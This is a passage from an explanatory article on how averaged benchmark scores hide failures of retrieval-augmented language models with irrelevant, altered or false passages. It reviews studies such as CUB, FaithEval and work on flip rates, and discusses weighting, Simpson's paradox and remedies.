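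The researchers chose which saved version of each model to test by its score on relevant passages, in effect giving that condition a weight of 100%. When they followed a two-answer model through training, its scores on random and relevant passages tended to move in opposite directions. Some of the collapse may therefore come from the choice of version, and a selection rule that counted irrelevant passages might have picked a better version.

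### Similar totals, opposite failures

Two models can also have similar averages and fail in opposite conditions. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models with relevant, altered and irrelevant passages. Under their fallback key, the correct response to an irrelevant passage is the answer the model gave without any passage. One of their datasets, CounterFact, consists of one-sentence facts such as Barack Obama's birthplace, which the altered version changes from Hawaii to France.

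| Model | Relevant | Altered | Irrelevant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.4 | 2.6 | 92.4 | 64.8 |

Command A, which Cohere built for retrieval-augmented generation, followed every altered passage and almost never kept its own answer when the passage was irrelevant. GPT-4.1 mini usually kept its own answer in both cases. Their averages differ by only 3.2 points. In this setup, GPT-4.1 mini would be a poor choice for a company that wants an assistant to respect corrections in its documents, and Command A would be a poor choice for one whose search often returns the wrong page. Command A's other two scores are perfect, so its score on irrelevant passages is the lowest its average allows.

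Much of this is due to the prompt. For CounterFact, the standard prompt was just the sentence to complete, with no instructions. With a prompt chosen for the task, GPT-4.1 mini's score on altered passages rose from 2.6 to 100.0, and its average rose to 92.8. The two collapses in the table are therefore failures of a model with a particular prompt, and a user might be able to fix them just by changing the prompt.

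Hagström and colleagues were mainly interested in techniques that change how much a model relies on its context. On two of their three datasets, they found that the average effect of these techniques on the total was close to zero, because each one helped in some conditions and hurt in others. For example, adaptive contrastive decoding blends the predictions a model makes with and without the passage. On Natural Questions, it had these effects on Pythia 6.9B, an open model that researchers often use:

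| Method | Relevant | Altered | Irrelevant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 52.7 | 43.9 | 16.2 | 37.6 |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | 43.8 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 37.5 |

Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the technique does nothing. In fact, it doubles the score on irrelevant passages and costs about eight or nine points in each of the other conditions. That might be a good trade for a system with a poor search engine and a bad one for a system with a good search engine. (The same cancellation can happen between individual questions within one condition, as Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found.)

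### Weights decide which model wins

The first T5-11B model in the earlier table looks much worse than the second, but some weights would put it ahead. Give the relevant condition a weight of $w$ and divide the rest equally among the other three. The first model leads by 2.49 points on relevant passages and trails by 29.11 points on the mean of the other conditions. The two models tie when $2.49w = 29.11(1 - w)$, which gives

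$$w = \frac{29.11}{29.11 + 2.49} \approx 0.92.$$

If relevant passages have more than about 92% of the weight, the first model has the higher average. At 95%, it leads by 80.1 to 79.1. A team might reach 95% by collecting its test questions from a system whose search nearly always works. The first model would then have the higher pooled average even though it fails to abstain on 72% of irrelevant passages.

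Nobody on that team would have chosen a weight of 95%. The weights in a pooled average depend on which passages were easy to find or make, and they change when someone filters the data.

*CUB* includes an extreme case. In its DRUID dataset, models check claims against evidence from the internet, and only 0.4% of the 4,302 test items (about 17) have irrelevant evidence. A model could fail all of these and lose only 0.4 points from its total. Hagström and colleagues describe the total as the average performance across all context types, which sounds like each type has equal weight, but their DRUID totals match an average pooled over all items.

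The difference can reverse a result. One technique in *CUB* suppresses the parts of a network that carry parametric knowledge, so that the model relies more on the passage. These are its effects on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on DRUID:

| Method | Relevant | Altered | Irrelevant | Pooled average | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 84.7 | 11.6 | 70.6 | 43.6 | 55.6 |
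| Parametric knowledge suppressed | 63.8 | 40.4 | 17.6 | 50.5 | 40.6 |

The technique raises the pooled average by 7 points and lowers the equal-weight average by 15. Neither average is very satisfactory, because the pooled one gives almost no weight to the irrelevant-evidence condition, while the equal-weight one gives a third of its weight to that condition's 17 items, where the drop from 70.6 to 17.6 is a change of just nine answers. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) describes the same problem in a leaderboard of six tests, where the smallest test contributes most of the random error in an equal-weight score and pooled scores mostly reflect the largest test. Changing the weights cannot make up for having too few items in a condition.

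*CUB* also tuned the techniques on a different mix of conditions from the one it tested on. It chose settings by their average score on a validation set split equally among three conditions, but one of those conditions had almost no weight in the DRUID totals it reported. A technique could therefore lose points on the total because its settings protected performance in that condition.

Changing the mix of subjects in a test can also change how models rank. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted questions from many existing tests by subject and skill, then repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 from this collection in four different mixes. A model's accuracy varied with the mix by 3.4 points on average in English and 5 points in Korean. When the researchers built a test for an imaginary legal chatbot, a different model came first than on a general mix. The study varied subjects rather than context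 conditions, but in both cases the average depends on how many questions of each kind the test includes.

### When the better model gets the lower score

An average can also mislead when it weights the conditions differently for different models. Suppose models X and Y each answer 1,000 questions, but with different mixes of passages.

| Model | Relevant | Irrelevant | Pooled average | Equal-weight average |
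|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% of 900 | 30% of 100 | 75% | 55% |
| Y | 85% of 500 | 40% of 500 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Y is more accurate than X in both conditions, yet X's pooled average is 12.5 points higher. X answers 750 items correctly, 720 with relevant passages and 30 with irrelevant ones. Y answers 625 correctly, 425 with relevant passages and 200 with irrelevant ones. X scores higher only because most of its items were easy. On X's mix of passages, Y would have scored 80.5%.

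This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) describes a well-known case from the University of California, Berkeley. In autumn 1973, the university accepted 44% of men who applied and 35% of women, which looked like discrimination against women. But women had a higher acceptance rate in most of the departments shown. The overall gap arose because men and women applied to the departments in different proportions.

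The reversal can't happen if both models' averages use the same condition weights. If Y beats X in every condition, each term in Y's weighted sum is larger, so its average is too. Giving every model the same items therefore prevents the reversal, whatever the weights are. It can happen when researchers compare pooled averages from two papers, or from two systems that each ran their own search.

In a weaker version of this effect, which can occur with a single model, the combined figure misleads by hiding a pattern rather than reversing a ranking. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a language model to be less biased in one respect makes it more biased in others. The researchers found no such harm with all contexts combined. When they separated the contexts, they found significant harm in ambiguous ones for bias about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.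 They call this Simpson's paradox as well.

The combined score is sometimes better to use than the separate scores. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) treats the choice between them as a second paradox, distinct from the reversal itself. Suppose X and Y are complete products, and X has more relevant passages because its search engine is better. A customer buying the whole product should prefer X, since its users get more correct answers. The combined score is right for this customer because the mix of passages is part of the product. A developer who already has a search engine and only needs a model to read the results should prefer Y.

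### When an average is legitimate

An average makes sense when all its parts measure the same thing. They can do so even when the answer key requires different responses in different conditions, as with the hospital assistant that answers only from approved documents. But if no user would want the combination of responses the key requires, the average doesn't measure anything useful, even if every score in it is sound.

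A report should also state its weights, which should match the intended use. Suppose a company finds from its logs that its search returns relevant passages for 70% of questions, irrelevant ones for 20%, altered or outdated ones for 5% and none for the remaining 5%. With these weights, the first T5-11B model scores 70.6 and the second 83.9. These scores estimate how often each model would respond as the company wants, if the test passages resemble the real ones. Few published averages have weights justified in this way. Equal weights would describe a system whose search finds nothing for a quarter of questions and false information for another quarter.

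Weighting conditions by how often they occur in real use still treats all errors as equally serious. If outdated medical leaflets are 5% of what a system retrieves, complete failure on them lowers its average by at most 5 points, but a patient who takes the dose from an old leaflet may be seriously harmed. A company could give such cases more weight, but the average would then measure something closer to expected harm than to accuracy, and the company should say so.

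An average also hides little when the condition scores are close together. If four scores are within 5 points of one another, their average is within 5 points of each, whatever the weights. A very high average also hides little, as long as no condition has a tiny weight. If a model's equal-weight average over four conditions is 98, none of its scores can be below 92. But readers can only check that the scores are close if the paper prints them, and then they hardly need the average.

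If the purpose is to rank models, researchers can recompute the ranking with other weights. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how language models use software tools for financial tasks, averages nine measures. Six of them depend on another language model's judgement, and together they carried two-thirds of the weight. When the researchers gave this group the same total weight as the other three measures, the ranking barely changed and the same five models stayed at the top. They got the same result when they replaced the mean with the median. The ranking evidently didn't depend much on the weights, so the average was a reasonable way to rank the models.

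*ATLAS* (2026), a long-document test, made a similar check on 26 models. It normally uses the harmonic mean, which penalises a very low score more than the ordinary mean does. For scores of 90, 90 and 30, the ordinary mean is 70 and the harmonic mean is 54. (The paper gives 50.6, which doesn't fit its own formula.) Switching to the ordinary mean moved no model by more than three places. This is good evidence that the ranking is stable, but a stable ranking can still include models that collapse in one condition. If every model does badly with irrelevant passages, any average will rank them in much the same order, and even the top-ranked model will handle those passages badly.

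## Failures that appear in one condition and not in others

A model that can answer a question from training can still fail in four main ways when the prompt includes a passage, and each failure produces a different pattern of scores. An irrelevant passage may lead the model to a wrong answer, which researchers call distraction. Or the model may abstain because the irrelevant passage doesn't contain the answer, instead of using its parametric knowledge. If the passage has been altered, the model may give its memorised answer when it should follow the text, or accept the false text when it should give the true answer.

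| Failure | None | Relevant | Irrelevant | Altered | An error if the key requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | High | High | Low, from wrong answers | Varies | The true answer, or abstention |
| Refusal to use parametric knowledge | High | High | Low, from abstentions | Varies | An answer from training |
| Keeping the memorised answer | High | High | High | Low | The passage's answer |
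| Accepting a false passage | High | High | Varies | Low | The true answer |

All four failures look the same in the first two columns, so a test limited to those conditions would not detect any of them. Distraction and refusal both lower accuracy when the passages are irrelevant, and telling them apart requires counting abstentions separately.

### Distraction

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. They tested Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on up to 500 questions from each of five datasets. The model got no passage, the top Google result from Wikipedia, a low-ranked result (about ninth on average), or a random passage (the top result for a different question). On four of the datasets, the model broke each question into steps and got a new passage at every step.

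The prompt also contained four to six worked examples. For the scores below, each example included its own top search result, except in the condition without passages, where the examples had no search results. The datasets use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | None | Top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 39.0 | 25.6 | 17.2 |
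| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 51.6 | 27.5 | 13.7 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 61.2 | 32.1 | 24.7 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 53.4 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 17.2 |

Random passages lowered all five scores, by 10.5 to 22.7 points. Even the top search result slightly lowered the scores on two datasets. Both include questions that a single web page is unlikely to answer, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros.

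The StrategyQA row probably understates the damage. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, and Yoran and colleagues give half a point when the model never reaches an answer. In their analysis of runs with random passages, the model failed to finish on 34.4% of StrategyQA questions, usually because it got stuck in a loop. Half credit for these questions adds about 17 points to a score in the low fifties.

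On Natural Questions, most of the distraction depended on the worked examples in the prompt. When the examples had no passages, the model scored 28.2 with random passages, only 1.4 points below the baseline. Yoran and colleagues suggest that examples with passages encourage the model to rely too much on whatever text it gets. The same model could look very easily distracted or hardly distracted at all, depending on the worked examples, which many papers put in an appendix.

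The researchers also read 240 cases in which the model was right without a passage and wrong with a low-ranked or random one. About 73% were real errors caused by the passage. In the others, either the scoring rule had missed an acceptable new answer, or the model's original reasoning had been wrong too.

When the model was distracted on Natural Questions, its wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases with low-ranked results, but in only 37% of cases with random passages. A test that only checks whether a response comes from the passage, like the one Li and colleagues use for irrelevant passages, would therefore miss many of these errors.

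One of two remedies that Yoran and colleagues tried uses a small separate model to judge whether the passage supports the answer. If it doesn't, the system gives the answer it would have given with no passage. With random passages on Natural Questions, this brought the score back to 29.4, almost exactly the baseline. But the filter also rejected useful passages, and the 2WikiMQA score with top results fell from 51.6 to 38.3.

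The other remedy was to fine-tune the model on 1,000 questions with an even mix of top, low-ranked and random passages. It then scored 33.8 on Natural Questions with random passages, compared with 34.1 for a model that never saw a passage in training or testing. With top results it scored 45.7, only slightly below the 46.3 of a model fine-tuned on top results alone. Using a larger model helped less. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 fell from 38.4 without passages to 28.8 with random ones, under the same kind of prompt as in the table.

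The problem persists in newer models. Irrelevant documents cut the scores of Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* by 30–40%. Its developers attribute the drop to their training data, in which the supplied documents always contained the answer, so the model learned to depend on them too much. Adding questions with irrelevant documents to that data reduced the drop to 10%. These figures are relative, so a model that scored 60% without documents would score between 36% and 42% with irrelevant documents before the fix, and 54% after it.

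Their test asks each factual question twice, both times after the same four worked examples, once without documents and once with them. In the version with documents, each example comes with documents that contain its answer, while the target question comes with related documents that don't contain its answer. This is close to the prompt that made Llama-2 most distractible, so the worked examples may account for part of the 30–40%. But if the developers used the same test before and after the extra training, the examples can't explain the improvement.

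Distraction can also be mild. In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on medical questions whose passages were largely irrelevant. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 64.5% to 62.2% and Llama-3.1-8B from 43.3% to 39.2%.

### Refusal to use parametric knowledge

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026), a study of tampering with retrieved text, reports the most extreme collapse. Fasolino tested Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on a machine with 8 GB of memory. A search system supplied three passages for each question, some from a fact-checking dataset and some that Fasolino wrote. Fasolino prompted the model to answer only from the supplied context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Each condition had 147 runs.

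| Condition | Correct | Abstained | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| Retrieved passages, unaltered | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Irrelevant passages | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The model abstained every time it was given irrelevant passages, although it had answered most of the same questions without any passage. Fasolino concludes that under this instruction the context replaces parametric knowledge rather than competing with it.

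Refusal also explains why accuracy was six points lower with retrieved passages than with none. The model answered eight questions correctly without context but not with it, and in these cases the search had failed to find relevant passages. For example, without context the model answered that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it replied "Not enough information" when the retrieved passages didn't mention his team. The "relevant" condition in this study therefore contains some irrelevant passages, and part of the collapse appears there too. Retrieval did reduce wrong answers, from 16.3% to 10.2%, so a user who minds errors more than refusals might still prefer it.

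Fasolino cautions that the fall from 83.7% to zero reflects a change of instruction as well as a change of passage. Without a context, an instruction to answer only from the context makes no sense, so the prompt in that condition told the model to use its own knowledge. The study has no condition that combines irrelevant passages with permission to fall back on that knowledge, which would have separated the two effects. The 147 runs also come from only 37 distinct questions, most of them about famous people and places.

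Whether this is a failure depends on the answer key. If the key requires the true answer in all three conditions, the equal-weight average is 53.8%. If it counts abstention as correct when the passages are irrelevant, the same responses average at least 87.1%.

A model can also fail in the opposite way and answer when the prompt tells it to abstain. To test this in *FaithEval*, Ming and colleagues had a language model rewrite about 2,400 passages so that they stayed on topic but no longer contained the answer. All 18 tested models scored at least 13.6 points lower on the rewritten passages than on the originals. Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored 76.8% on the originals, close to the best model's 80.1%, but only 7.4% on the rewritten passages. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, but the best model still reached only 71.8%.

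These scores don't show where the unwanted answers came from, which would matter to a user. A model would score zero whether it ignored the passage and gave the true answer from training or guessed based on a tempting name in the text.

Fasolino's 8-billion-parameter model abstained perfectly and a larger one in *FaithEval* almost never did, so the ability to abstain doesn't depend on size alone. The passages may partly explain the difference. Fasolino's were off topic, so it was easy to see that they held no answer, while a passage in *FaithEval* might discuss commuters in Dallas in detail and lack only the year mentioned in the question.

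### Keeping the memorised answer

Li and colleagues studied this failure in 2022 in five Google models from the T5 and PaLM families, with 3 billion to 540 billion parameters. They altered passages from TriviaQA and tested the models only on questions that all five could answer correctly without a passage, so each model had a memorised answer that conflicted with the text.

Larger models were better at ordinary TriviaQA questions with a passage, but they followed the altered passages less often. This was true of both the original models and versions fine-tuned for question answering. An average over the two conditions might hardly change with size, because one score rises as the other falls.

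Li and colleagues compared four ways of fine-tuning, none of which used altered passages, and found that the training data made a large difference to how often a model gave the altered passage's answer.

| Fine-tuning data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer is the target even when the passage is irrelevant | 15% | 37% |
| A passage counts as relevant if it contains the answer | 20% | 51% |
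| Stricter checks that the passage supports the answer | 33% | 54% |
| The same checks, with TriviaQA left out | 52% | 69% |

Each successive row of the table has less training data in which the passage doesn't support the required answer. Such examples teach a model that it can ignore the text. TriviaQA has many of them because a search system collected its passages. The models trained without TriviaQA did best, even though the test passages come from it. The best method more than tripled PaLM's rate and nearly doubled T5's.

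Adding altered passages to the training data helped far more. With Li and colleagues' full method, the largest PaLM model followed 24 times as many altered passages as it did after the fine-tuning in the top row. Since the higher rate can't exceed 100%, the top-row rate was at most about 4%. The two versions did about equally well on ordinary passages, so they would have scored about the same on a standard reading test.

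This remedy might teach a model the false answers as facts. Li and colleagues checked for this by asking the training questions again without passages. The largest PaLM model's answers matched the false ones 0.6% of the time before training and 0.7% after. The largest rise in any model was from 6.1% to 7.2%.

*FaithEval* found the same failure in much stronger models. Its altered passages support false answers to school science questions, and a model is scored on whether it gives the answer the passage supports. Without a passage, nearly half of the 18 models scored over 90% on the original questions, and GPT-4o scored 96.3%. With the altered passages, GPT-4o scored 47.5%. People scored 95% on a sample of the same items, so the passages were clear enough.

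GPT-4o was graded against the true answer without a passage and against the false answer with one, so the fall of 49 points does not mean it became worse at science or reading. If it had ignored the passages completely, it would have scored close to zero with them. Its score of 47.5% suggests that it followed the passage about half the time.

Later tests suggest that this problem persists but that prompts can sometimes fix it. In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 still resisted implausible passages. In *CUB*, GPT-4.1 mini's performance collapsed on altered facts, but a suitable prompt prevented this.

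### Accepting a false passage

Huang and colleagues use a true-answer key, so following an altered passage counts as an error. They tested Qwen2.5-7B with correct and with false passages and scored its answers by exact match. The correct and false passages came with separate sets of questions, so each set has its own baseline.

| Type of question | No passage | Correct passage | No passage | False passage |
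|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 31.7% | 74.4% | 32.3% | 11.3% |
| Multi-step, one step falsified | 27.7% | 65.7% | 25.9% | 13.5% |
| Multi-step, several steps falsified | 24.7% | 66.4% | 25.8% | 8.1% |

For single-step questions, average accuracy is 42.8% with passages and 32.0% without. Retrieval helps when the passage is correct, but when the passage is false, the model loses about two-thirds of its accuracy and does worse than it would with no passage. A reader who saw only the two averages would miss this failure.

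Huang and colleagues trained the model to resist false passages. They had several models debate each question, then reinforced the correct answers from the debates and suppressed the wrong ones. On single-step questions, this raised scores substantially, to 37.5% with false passages and 86.9% with correct ones, but the gap is still 49 points.

The training also caused some models to stop too soon after finding the right answer, for example by writing "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom". Exact match counts this as wrong, as it does a false answer taken from the passage, so the side effect could be mistaken for a problem with false passages. Without the part of the method that discourages early stopping, the average over the six scores with passages fell from 65.5% to 61.4%.

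A low score under the true-answer key doesn't prove that a model took its answer from the passage, either. Fasolino measured this separately from correctness. It used simple rules to alter names, numbers or the meaning of a sentence in up to three retrieved passages, then recorded whether the response contained the altered detail.

| Passages actually altered | Correct answers lost | Altered detail repeated | Abstained |
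|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The "lost" column covers only questions the model had answered correctly with the original passages, while the other columns cover all runs. With three altered passages, the model lost 72% of its correct answers but repeated false details in only 15% of its responses. Much of this loss again seems to come from refusals. The responses that repeated a false detail often didn't endorse it, since 57.6% of them also said that the context was insufficient.

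The rise in abstention is hard to interpret because the rows contain different questions. The rules could alter a passage only if it contained a name or number they could change, so the top row consists of questions whose passages had none. With unaltered text, the model abstained on 31.3% of these questions, compared with 12.2% of all questions. Such passages may also be less likely to contain an answer.

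The type of alteration also mattered. The model repeated a swapped name or number in 15.2% of runs, but it repeated an inserted negation, such as a claim that Barack Obama was never the 44th president, in only 1.1%. A test that used only negations might suggest that the model rarely repeats false text.

Stronger models also accept false passages. In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 often did so even when the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge, so it made both kinds of error with altered passages. GPT-5.2 is no longer among the newest models, and the 2026 results on distraction and refusal come from open models with 7 to 80 billion parameters. Those results show that the failures persist in models a company might run itself, but they are weaker evidence about the best commercial systems.

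### Remedies that help in one condition and hurt in another

Many of the remedies above push a model towards or away from the passage, so they might fix one failure but cause another. Hagström and colleagues tested this in *CUB*, using the fallback key.

The irrelevant passages vary in difficulty. In CounterFact, they are random facts. In Natural Questions, each one is the best-matching other paragraph from the same Wikipedia page, which is closer to what a search engine returns by mistake.

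The nine-model edition of the benchmark covers GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Command A, and six Qwen2.5 models (three sizes, each with and without training to follow instructions). Hagström and colleagues applied seven techniques, though not every technique works with every model.

| Technique | How it works | Meant to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on a mix of context conditions, as Li and colleagues did | Both |
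| Prompting | Picks the best of 12 prompts for each model and dataset | Both |
| Multi-agent | The model checks whether the passage is relevant and whether its answer fits the passage, then revises | Both |
| PH3 +context | Switches off parts of the network that recall facts from training | Use of the passage |
| COIECD | Detects a conflict between passage and training, and then favours the passage | Use of the passage |
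| PH3 +memory | Switches off parts of the network that read from the passage | Resistance to irrelevant text |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | Blends predictions made with and without the passage | Resistance to irrelevant text |

No technique was best in all conditions. PH3 +context consistently improved scores with altered passages and lowered them with irrelevant ones. Adaptive contrastive decoding did the reverse. The multi-agent method clearly helped with irrelevant passages but did little for the other two kinds, which suggests that models recognise irrelevant passages more easily than they make good use of relevant ones. Choosing a better prompt was the safest option because it caused no large losses in any condition.

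Some of these results would change sign if the answer key required the true answer. The gain from PH3 +context with altered passages means the model repeats more false statements, so a developer worried about outdated medical leaflets should count it as a loss.

The trade-off probably arises because a model that is more confident in its own answer is harder to distract and also harder to correct. Hagström and colleagues measured the probability that each model gave its answer before it saw a passage, and calculated the rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between this probability and the model's later scores. Higher confidence went with better scores on irrelevant passages in CounterFact and Natural Questions (about 0.36) and with worse scores on altered passages in CounterFact (−0.44). These correlations are moderate but in the expected directions.

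But the trade-off isn't inevitable. With Li and colleagues' full method, the largest PaLM model was six times as good at avoiding answers from irrelevant passages as it was with ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.6 times as good as the original model. It also followed far more altered passages. Their method trains the model to assess whether a passage is relevant before choosing which source to use, whereas PH3 changes the model's reliance on all passages, useful or not.

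Good results on simple tests may not carry over to harder ones. Every model given prompting, PH3 +context or fine-tuning reached or kept a perfect score on CounterFact's altered sentences. The same techniques produced no comparable improvement on Natural Questions or DRUID, where the passages are longer and more realistic.

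## Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

A score for one condition is also an average over questions, so it can hide changes too. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions without a passage and gets 700 right. Researchers then add an irrelevant passage to each question, and the model gets 695 right. The totals don't show which questions the model got right each time, so the small drop in accuracy, from 70.0% to 69.5%, doesn't establish that the passages hardly mattered. To find out, researchers have to compare the two responses to each question.

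| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Wrong without it | 95 | 205 | 300 |
| Total | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

In this example, 100 right answers became wrong and 95 wrong answers became right. If $b$ is the number of answers lost, $c$ the number gained and $N$ the number of questions, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{c - b}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b + c}{N}.$$

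Accuracy fell by only 0.5 points because the gains cancelled nearly all the losses, but 19.5% of the questions flipped.

The two accuracy scores put only loose limits on the flip rate. A model could go from 700 to 695 by losing 5 answers and gaining none, or by losing 305 and gaining 300. A reader who knows only the two scores can therefore say that the flip rate is somewhere between 0.5% and 60.5%. (Whether a drop of five questions could be chance is a separate matter, which calls for a significance test on paired answers.)

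The flips can matter to users, though a developer who only wants a high total might not care about them. Suppose a company tests its assistant without search, approves 700 answers and then adds search. If the search returns irrelevant pages, 100 of the approved answers become wrong, and the 95 new right answers don't help the people who ask those 100 questions.

In 2020, Petroni and colleagues counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. The table shows BERT's results on T-REx, a set of 34,039 facts from Wikipedia. The last two columns are percentages of all questions.

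| Passage | Accuracy | Change from no passage | Changed for the better | Changed for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 31.8 | −0.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Written by another language model | 31.1 | −1.2 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Retrieved by a search | 43.1 | +10.8 | 17.2 | 6.3 |
| Known to be related | 62.6 | +30.3 | 34.0 | 3.6 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the irrelevant passages and the machine-written ones appear almost equally harmless, but the machine-written ones changed more than twice as many answers. Even with passages known to be related, BERT got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. In nearly all of these cases, the passage contained the correct answer.

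### What each rate is a share of

A flip rate means little without a stated denominator. In the constructed example, the 100 lost answers are 10% of all questions but 14.3% of the 700 that the model had answered correctly. The 95 gained answers are 9.5% of all questions but 31.7% of the 300 it had answered wrongly.

Havaldar and Santus, in their study of questions about public companies, define three rates that compare each response with the model's response to the same question without context:

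- The correction rate counts answers that go from wrong to right when the model gets context. The natural denominator is the questions the model got wrong without context, though the definition doesn't specify one.
- The misleading rate is the share of answers that were right without context and become wrong with false context.
- The distraction rate is the share of answers that were right without context and become wrong with irrelevant context.

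In the constructed example, the distraction rate is 14.3%. The 95 gains don't affect this rate, so readers also need a measure of gains. Havaldar and Santus give no figures for the correction rate, so readers can't tell how far gains offset losses in their study.

They took 2,135 companies from 15 stock indices and collected each one's industry, founding year, headquarters and key people from Wikipedia. They turned each fact into two four-option multiple-choice questions, one asking for the fact and the other for the company it belongs to. They put the resulting questions, roughly 15,000 to 17,000, to six models. They prompted the models to use the context "if helpful".

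The paper describes the false and irrelevant contexts inconsistently. In the fullest account, both start from the Wikipedia summary of a company that is one of the wrong options. For a question about Apple's industry, the irrelevant context might be the summary of Johnson & Johnson. The false context is the same summary with Apple's name in place of Johnson & Johnson's, so it describes Apple as a pharmaceutical corporation. Elsewhere, the paper describes the irrelevant context as Apple's own summary with extra material, and the false context as Apple's own summary with one fact changed.

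Havaldar and Santus grouped the stock indices by how accurate each model was without context and calculated rates for each group. The table shows results on headquarters questions for the group where each model was most accurate. The accuracy figures are the midpoints of these groups' accuracy ranges.

| Model | Accuracy without context | Misleading rate | Distraction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 58% | 1% |
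| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 77% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 98% | 67% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 75% | 27% |
| Llama 70B | 94% | 78% | 4% |
| Llama 8B | 76% | 73% | 30% |

GPT-5 lost 58% of its correct answers when the passage was about the right company but false, and 1% when it was about another company. If the most detailed description of these passages is correct, they differ only in a name. However, the misleading rate is scored against the true answers. If the scoring instead rewarded following the passage, many of the same changed answers would count as correct.

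Misleading rates varied a lot by question type, ranging from 53% to 95% for industry and from 15% to 66% for key people. One likely reason is that many of the false summaries don't mention any key people. Havaldar and Santus dropped 86% of key-people questions from the correct-context condition because the company's summary didn't include the person's surname. They describe no such filter for the false context, so a model may often have kept its answer because the passage didn't contradict it.

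A high distraction rate can also be due to guessing. If a model guesses at random among four options, then guesses again with a passage present, it will miss about 75% of the questions it first got right. Its distraction rate will be 75% even though the passage had no effect. On founding years, Llama 8B's accuracy without context was about 24% to 35%, so guessing may explain much of its distraction rates, which were between 39% and 76%. Claude Sonnet 4 had similar distraction rates on founding years, from 64% to 80%, but guessing can't explain all of them. In its best group, it was right about 76% of the time without context. If it knew some of those answers and guessed the rest, guessing would produce a distraction rate of about 8%, but the actual rate was 64%.

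*RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) uses a different baseline for counting losses. It damaged a collection of reference documents in several ways and measured how many answers changed from those the model gave with clean documents. False content overturned 25–72% of the answers that were right with clean documents, and it did substantially more harm than uninformative content. The choice of baseline greatly affects the measured loss. The smallest model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 42.3% without documents, 98.6% with clean ones and 27% with factually corrupted ones. These scores mean it lost at least 72% of the answers it got right with clean documents and at least 35% of those it got right without documents.

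The same two-by-two table works for other changes to a system. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) uses it to study the effects of a company replacing its search engine. A search counts as successful if its results include at least one relevant passage. With ten results per query, on 3,452 queries from Natural Questions, the older keyword method BM25 succeeded on 1,600 and the neural method E5 succeeded on 2,959. E5 fixed 1,422 of BM25's failures (76.8%) and broke 63 of its successes (3.9%). With one result per query, E5 broke 28.6% of BM25's successes. These flips are in the search results, and the model's final answer doesn't always change with them.

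Irankhah and Arif also made small adjustments to BM25's settings, which turned 20 to 23 of the 1,600 successes into failures. The three neural methods they tested turned 63 to 97 into failures. The BM25 result shows how many flips to expect from a trivial change.

### Flips without any change of context

A language model's output is often partly random, so the model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If its probability of being right is $p$, exactly one of two independent attempts is correct with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is zero when the model is always right or always wrong, and reaches its maximum of one half when $p$ is 0.5.

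This could account for every flip in the constructed example. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right on 390 of the 1,000 questions and always gives the same answer to the others. Two runs with identical prompts would then produce about 195 flips. Researchers who ask each question once in each condition can't tell these flips from the effect of the passage. (BERT's flips in the 2020 study are an exception, because BERT always ranks the possible answers in the same order when the input is the same.)

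*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well models operate particle physics software, ran ten models five times with the same prompts and settings. In 49 of 280 combinations of model and task (17.5%), the model passed in some runs and failed in others. The tasks are very different from question answering, but the result shows that reruns alone can produce many flips.

Grading can add further variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured how often language models used as graders changed their verdicts when they graded the same material again. Even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness, the rate ranged from 0.13% of items for one grader to 5–10% for another.

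### Twenty attempts at each question

To separate the effect of context from these random changes, Zhang and colleagues asked every question many times. They built ten contexts with no information in them, each 10,000 tokens long, by drawing at random from 10,000 made-up strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa". The model saw one of these contexts in a separate message before the question.

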